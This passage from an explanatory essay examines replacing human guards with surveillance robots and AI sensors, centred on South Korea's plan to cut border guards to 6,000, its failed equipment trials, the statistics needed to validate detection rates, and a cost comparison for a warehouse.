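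Storing all this would cost little. At 72 alarms an hour and five megabytes per clip, the depot would produce less than nine gigabytes a day, or about 1.6 terabytes in six months. Most of the people in the clips would be employees and passers-by, so the company should delete clips after a fixed period unless they relate to an incident.

The law requires only some of these records. For high-risk systems, the AI Act requires automatic logs, which companies must keep for at least six months. For remote biometric identification, it also requires a record of who checked each match. It does not specifically require a record of how long an operator's queue was or how many machines she was assigned.

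The December 2025 draft at the UN talks on autonomous weapons asked states to investigate incidents that may have broken the laws of war. An earlier draft had also required a weapon's effects to be "traceable and explainable" to those responsible for its use. Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE consultation on lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2026) objected to the removal of that wording. The text adopted in September does not mention traceability or explainability, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026). Armies that want usable records will have to require them in their own contracts and orders.

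The manager should not be the only one holding the records, because they may incriminate him. After the collision in Palo Alto, the public had only Knightscope's word for what its robot had recorded. Sending a daily copy to an insurer or outside inspector would make later changes easy to detect and let investigators start work without asking the people under investigation for evidence.

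## How to decide how many human guards can be removed

The depot manager put one operator in charge of twelve robots without first trying this on a windy night. South Korea faces a similar decision along its whole northern border, where it wants to cut the number of soldiers at its general outposts from about 22,000 to about 6,000 by 2040. The cut depends on new surveillance equipment, but the defence ministry announced the target before any supplier had passed the equipment trials.

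### South Korea's plan

On 7 April 2026 the defence minister, Ahn Gyu-back, said that the other 16,000 or so soldiers would move to bases further back and return in an emergency, according to Yun. Ahn argued that keeping troops lined up along the fence had become "physically impossible", Stars and Stripes (2026) reported. Critics doubted that technology could make up for so many soldiers while North Korea was strengthening its positions and its troops were crossing the line more often. Two days later Ahn replied on Facebook that 6,000 was a goal for about 2040, and that each stage would follow a review of whether it was workable, according to the Paraguayan newspaper ABC Color. Kang Shin-chul was minister by November, according to Segye Ilbo's *당정, 육사 충청 이전…통합교육 맡는 국군사관학교 2029년 출범* ("Government and ruling party to move the military academy to Chungcheong"), so he will have to keep Ahn's promise.

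The army presented its part of the plan in October. Brigades of the front-line divisions now take turns guarding the fence. Dedicated security groups will take over, and the army will assess the first two before it forms larger brigades (Hwang, 2026, *Army plans new GOP security units as border surveillance shifts toward AI*). The later dates in the table come from Oh (오, 2026), *육군, 군단별 'GOP 경비여단' 만든다… 경계병력 2만2000명→6000명* ("Army to create GOP security brigades in each corps: guard force from 22,000 to 6,000").

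| Date | Planned step |
|---|---|
| 1 October 2027 | First security groups start work in the 5th and 22nd Divisions |
| 2028 | New surveillance equipment along the fence is complete |
| 2031 | AI-based surveillance covers the coast |
| 2033 | An AI-based system for controlling guard operations is complete |
| 2040 | About 6,000 guards work with walking robots, drones and remotely fired guns |

The main reason for the plan is that South Korea has fewer and fewer young men. The ministry counted 332,000 men aged 20 in 2019 and 257,000 in 2022, and expects 228,000 in 2035 and 120,000 in 2043, according to Song Dae-seong (송, 2026), in *병역자원 33만→12만…드론·로봇·AI로 바뀌는 전장* ("Conscription pool from 330,000 to 120,000: drones, robots and AI change the battlefield"). The number falls by only about 11 per cent between 2022 and 2035, then by 47 per cent in the next eight years. The Korea Times' *Defense minister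 pushes military overhaul to address troop shortage* gives a more worrying forecast, with conscripts falling from 220,000 in 2025 to 160,000 "in the coming years". Even so, by the ministry's figures, the army has several years to test its machines before it has to depend on them.

Because of the shortage, the army may also be unable to keep all of the 16,000 soldiers further back. Keeping them all would save no manpower, but any whose posts are eliminated as recruitment falls can't come forward in an emergency. The army will also need soldiers for the infantry battalion it wants to add to each brigade behind the fence.

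### The trials that every bidder failed

The equipment due in 2028 would replace nearly all of the existing fence system, at a cost of 465.1 billion won (about $350 million). It is apparently separate from the AI cameras that the 22nd Division has used since January 2025. Three companies tested their systems in the 9th Division's area in 2025, and all three failed. The procurement agency, DAPA, invited new bids in March 2026, and both companies that took part failed because of too many false alarms. Jeon (전, 2026) describes both rounds in *GOP 과학화경계 내년 예산 90% 잘려…51억만 사실상 ‘올스톱’* ("GOP surveillance budget for next year cut by 90%, leaving 5.1 billion won and a virtual standstill").

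The military allowed an average of five false alarms a month for each 500 metres of sensor. On the 30 kilometres of land border that the 22nd Division guards, that would be 300 a month, or ten a day. But the limit counted only alarms caused by a malfunction. DAPA calls alarms from animals, wind or rain "unnecessary alarms" and excludes them, reasoning that equipment that detects a deer has worked properly.

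This distinction helps engineers find faults, but an operator has to open an alarm before she can know that a deer caused it. A system could pass with five malfunctions a month on one stretch of fence and 5,000 alarms from deer and wind. At 30 seconds each, the deer and wind alarms would take almost 42 hours to check. The trials also ran only from June to November, so no supplier had to show that its system worked in snow.

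On 16 November 2026 the National Assembly's defence committee cut the project's 2027 budget from 50 billion won to 5.1 billion. It told DAPA to rewrite the requirement and the tender to suit field conditions, then start again fairly and transparently, according to Park Su-chan in *KF-21·아파치 예산 늘었는데…GOP·자폭드론은 왜 깎였나* ("Budgets for the KF-21 and Apache rose, so why were the GOP and suicide drones cut?"). The full Assembly passed the defence budget on 2 December, but neither the ministry's summary in Korea JoongAng Daily's *Defense budget for 2027 at record 72.6 trillion won* (2026) nor Segye Ilbo's report gives the final figure for the fence system. Jeon reports that the project is expected to be delayed by more than a year. The first security groups could therefore start work in October 2027 with much the same equipment as today.

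### Why a staffing target puts pressure on the test

Every bidder has failed, so DAPA intends to review whether the requirement or the trial conditions are too strict. They may be. Suppose an operator watches six kilometres of fence and can spend ten minutes of each hour on alarms. At 30 seconds per alarm, she can check 480 a day, or 40 for each 500 metres. Judged by her time alone, the limit of five malfunctions a month is very strict, but setting no limit on alarms caused by deer and wind is far too lax. Operators who see hundreds of false alarms a day may also stop believing them, so a sensible limit would be well below 480 and would cover alarms from every cause.

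If Yang is right, the South Korean military relaxed a requirement that its existing system failed to meet, so that commanders could claim an achievement. Nobody can show that a stricter requirement would have prevented that system's frequent false alarms. A staffing target gives officials another reason to relax a requirement that a system fails.

Ahn announced the figure of 6,000 after the first round of trials had failed and before the second was over. Once planners have reorganised divisions and promised new battalions based on that figure, a failed trial disrupts all of their plans, which gives officials a reason to make the trials easier. The problems this hides may not come to light until somebody gets through the fence. Officials can weaken a trial without acting in bad faith, because each change can look reasonable by itself. They might leave out alarms caused by deer because the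 sensor did detect something, skip winter testing because the contract has to be signed by December, and allow a retest because a cable was loose.

The ministry can reduce the pressure by treating 6,000 as a forecast, setting the actual number from test results, and having someone outside the project judge the trials. If DAPA changes the requirement, it can publish its reasons and state which of the systems that failed would have passed under the new one. If all of them would have passed with no improvement in the equipment, DAPA would need a very good reason for the change.

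### How many staged intrusions a test needs

A system that detects only 90 per cent of intruders would still detect 20 out of 20 in about one test in eight. A supplier's perfect score in a test of that size therefore does not prove that its system detects more than 90 per cent.

If a system detects a share *p* of intruders, it has a chance of *p*^*n* of detecting all of *n* staged intrusions. To show 95 per cent detection with 95 per cent confidence, the test has to be long enough that a system no better than 95 per cent would get a perfect score at most one time in 20:

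0.95^*n* ≤ 0.05

The smallest whole number that satisfies this is 59, or 299 for 99 per cent detection. A tester who allows some misses needs more intrusions for the same confidence.

| Detection rate to show | No misses | One miss allowed | Two misses allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29 | 46 | 61 |
| 95% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 | 628 |

Short tests are also more likely to reject good equipment. A system that detects 99 per cent of intruders has only a 55 per cent chance of detecting all 59 in a test. If the test has 124 intrusions and allows two misses, the system's chance of passing rises to 87 per cent, while the required detection rate remains 95 per cent with the same confidence. An army worried about rejecting good equipment should therefore pay for a longer test before lowering the required detection rate.

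Every attempt at the test has to count. A system that detects exactly 95 per cent of intruders passes the test of 59 about one time in 20, but if its supplier may try ten times, it has a 39 per cent chance of passing at least once.

The calculation assumes that the staged intrusions are independent and resemble real ones. If the same soldier walks the same path 59 times in one evening, the test shows little more than that the system can detect that soldier on that path. The conditions matter as much as the number of intrusions. A system that detects everyone in clear air but only 60 per cent of people in fog will still pass about one time in five if three of the 59 intrusions take place in fog.

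Showing 95 per cent detection separately in each of four seasons takes 236 intrusions without a miss. Showing it for every combination of season, three kinds of weather and three ways of moving would take 2,124. Few armies would pay for that, so it makes sense to concentrate on the combinations in which the robot is most likely to miss someone, such as a person crawling through wet summer undergrowth or wading along a drain in fog. The testers should choose the routes and disguises without telling the supplier.

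Waiting for real intruders instead of running a test would take too long. If one person a year crossed a stretch of fence, collecting the 59 cases needed for the shorter test would take 59 years.

### Testing the operators as well

A trial of the equipment alone can't justify removing a guard, because the operator may dismiss a correct alarm. For 95 per cent of intruders to get a response, the machine and the operator would each have to be right about 97.5 per cent of the time. The test therefore has to be unannounced and include the soldiers who will do the job, on an ordinary night shift, with the planned number of sensors per operator.

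Staging 59 intrusions in one week would spoil such a test, since the operators would soon expect an intruder every few hours. If ten outposts each have one staged intrusion a week at unpredictable times, 299 intrusions take 30 weeks, and a full year gives 520 and covers every season. The result is an average for the ten outposts, so it could look good even if one of them performs badly. An outpost that misses two or three of its 52 intrusions needs a closer look.

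Detection is only one thing to measure. The conditions in the table are examples for an imaginary outpost, and planners would have to work out the conditions for a real one from its terrain.

| What to measure | How to test it | Example of a condition |
|---|---|---|
| Intruders that get a response | Send people across without notice | At least 95% in every season, with 95% confidence |
| Alarms of every kind | Count them for a year, including the worst storm | No more than 20 an hour for each operator |
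| Time to respond | Time from the crossing until soldiers reach the person | Under 10 minutes in nine cases out of ten |
| Time to notice a dead sensor | Cover a lens or unplug a camera without notice | Under 5 minutes in nine cases out of ten |

The last two conditions use "nine cases out of ten" because an average can hide a few very slow responses.

### Removing guards in steps

Before it removes anyone, the army can run the machines and the existing guards side by side for a year. The guards must not hear the machines' alarms during the comparison, or they will get credit for intruders they did not notice themselves. Suppose the army stages 200 intrusions with these results:

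| | Machines detect | Machines miss |
|---|---|---|
| Guards detect | 170 | 15 |
| Guards miss | 9 | 6 |

The guards detect 185 intruders and the machines, with their operators, detect 179. If the two were equally good, a difference at least this large would still arise by chance about three times in ten. Six intruders get through while both are on duty and 21 get through with the machines alone, so removing the guards lets in 15 more, even if the machines are as good as the guards. An army has to decide whether it can accept those 15 or should improve the machines before it removes the guards.

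The machines could also do better than the guards in this comparison. Nobody knows what share of intruders the present 22,000 soldiers detect, and the crossings at Goseong and Ganghwa suggest that it is well below 100 per cent. If the soldiers detect 80 per cent, rejecting machines that detect 90 per cent would make little sense.

The army could then cut the number of guards from 22,000 to 6,000 in four steps of 4,000, each lasting at least a year so that it includes a winter and a rainy season. With the year of parallel running, that would take at least five years. Even if the new equipment is not ready until 2030, there would be time to repeat several steps before 2040.

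Before soldiers leave at each step, the army should write down the condition for bringing them back. For example, guards might return to a sector if four or more of its last 20 staged intrusions go undetected. If the true detection rate is 95 per cent, this rule will recall them by mistake after fewer than 2 per cent of such batches. If the rate has fallen to 80 per cent, the rule has a 59 per cent chance of recalling them after one batch and an 83 per cent chance of doing so within two. A stricter rule of two misses in 20 would catch the decline sooner, but would recall guards to a good sector after about one in every four batches. Commanders would probably start to ignore it, much as operators ignore a camera that constantly raises alarms.

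South Korea's pilot has some of these features, since the army will start with two divisions and assess them before going further. But it will be hard to compare the two divisions with their past results. The 5th Division is due to take over guard battalions from the neighbouring 6th in 2028, according to Song Tae-hwa (송) in *병력 감소에… 압록강 진격했던 육군6사단 예비사단화* ("As troop numbers fall, the 6th Division becomes a reserve division"). If results change that year, the cause could be the new security group, the extra battalions or any new equipment. The army could partly solve this by staging the same intrusions in a division that keeps the old arrangement.

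Reversing a step also requires soldiers who still know how to guard the fence. Many get that experience through today's rotation. Once the dedicated groups take over, the combat units behind them will have more time for other training but will no longer stand guard. Army conscripts serve 18 months, so within two years hardly any in those units will have spent a night at an outpost. The army could send each rear battalion to the fence for a week or two a year, with the screens switched off for part of the time. It would also have to keep the barracks, thermal sights and paths in working order.

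Whole units are even harder to bring back. South Korea disbanded its 27th Division in November 2022 and divided its soldiers and equipment between two others. Veterans quoted in KBS's *“굿바이 이기자!” 역사로 남은 27사단* (2022) ("Goodbye, 'Let's win!': the 27th Division passes into history") would have preferred the American practice of deactivating a unit but preserving its flag and traditions so that the army can revive it later. Similarly, if the army keeps together a cadre of officers and sergeants who know the sector, it can rebuild the guard around them.

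### Counting everyone the machines need

Counting only the soldiers at the fence overstates the saving. In *드론 30배 늘리면 병력도 줄까* ("Will thirty times as many drones mean fewer troops?"), Song Dae-seong points out that drones and robots still need people to operate and repair them, analyse their pictures and protect their networks. For example, the American MQ-9 drone has nobody on board, but it needs a basic crew of a pilot and a sensor operator, plus a ground station and maintenance staff. In June 2026 the US Marine Corps set up a unit just to maintain large drones.

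A force of 6,000 soldiers working eight-hour shifts can fill at most 2,000 posts at any moment. Along a border of roughly 250 kilometres, that is eight people per kilometre, before anyone goes on leave or falls ill. If the 6,000 include commanders, cooks and mechanics, far fewer are available to judge alarms and go out to the fence. If the mechanics are civilian contractors, they aren't counted in the 6,000, but someone still has to pay them and get them to broken cameras in bad weather.

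The same kind of count can change the result for a private company. A warehouse might have two guards on duty for 12 hours every night. At the median American guard's wage cited earlier, $16.79 an hour, their wages come to about $147,000 a year. The owner is considering two patrol robots.

One public price for such machines comes from South Korea, where the police want to buy 300 four-legged robots. Opposition politicians who wanted to cut the project put its cost at 45 billion won, according to Song Gi-uk (송, 2026) in *野 예결위 "내년 예산안 구제불능…104조 미래대응기금 전액 국채 상환해야"* ("Opposition budget committee members call next year's budget beyond saving"). That is 150 million won, or about $113,000, per robot. The total may include training and charging stations, and a wheeled warehouse robot might cost much less.

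The table spreads that price over five years. It assumes that maintenance costs a tenth of the price each year, that a remote operator earns a guard's wage and supervises seven robots, and that ten sites can share one guard in a patrol car.

| Cost per year | Two guards | Two robots and one guard | Two robots and a shared patrol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guards on site | $147,000 | $73,500 | $0 |
| Robots | $0 | $45,200 | $45,200 |
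| Maintenance | $0 | $22,600 | $22,600 |
| Share of the remote operator | $0 | $21,000 | $21,000 |
| Share of the patrol guard | $0 | $0 | $7,400 |
| Total | $147,000 | $162,300 | $96,200 |

With these figures, the owner loses money by replacing one guard and saves about $51,000 a year by replacing both. Replacing both also removes the only people who could reach an intruder within a minute or two. One extra theft a year worth more than that amount would cancel the saving, and so might an injury to a night worker whom nobody found until morning.

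The result depends heavily on the assumptions. If the robots cost half as much to buy and maintain, keeping one guard becomes about $19,000 a year cheaper than keeping two. If false alarms limit the operator to three robots instead of seven, the operator's share of the cost rises by $28,000, which cancels that saving. The owner therefore needs to know how many alarms the site produces before signing a contract, and a vendor's demonstration in quiet conditions won't show this.

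A warehouse can use a simpler trial than a border. The owner can rent the robots for a few months that include bad weather, keep both guards, and ask someone the guards don't know to enter the yard on 29 nights. If the robots and their operator catch all 29 entries, the owner can be 95 per cent confident that they detect at least 90 per cent of such entries. The owner can then remove one guard and repeat the test before deciding about the other. The contract with the security firm should let the owner bring back the second guard at short notice, because a firm that loses most of its staff every year may no longer employ anyone who knows the building.
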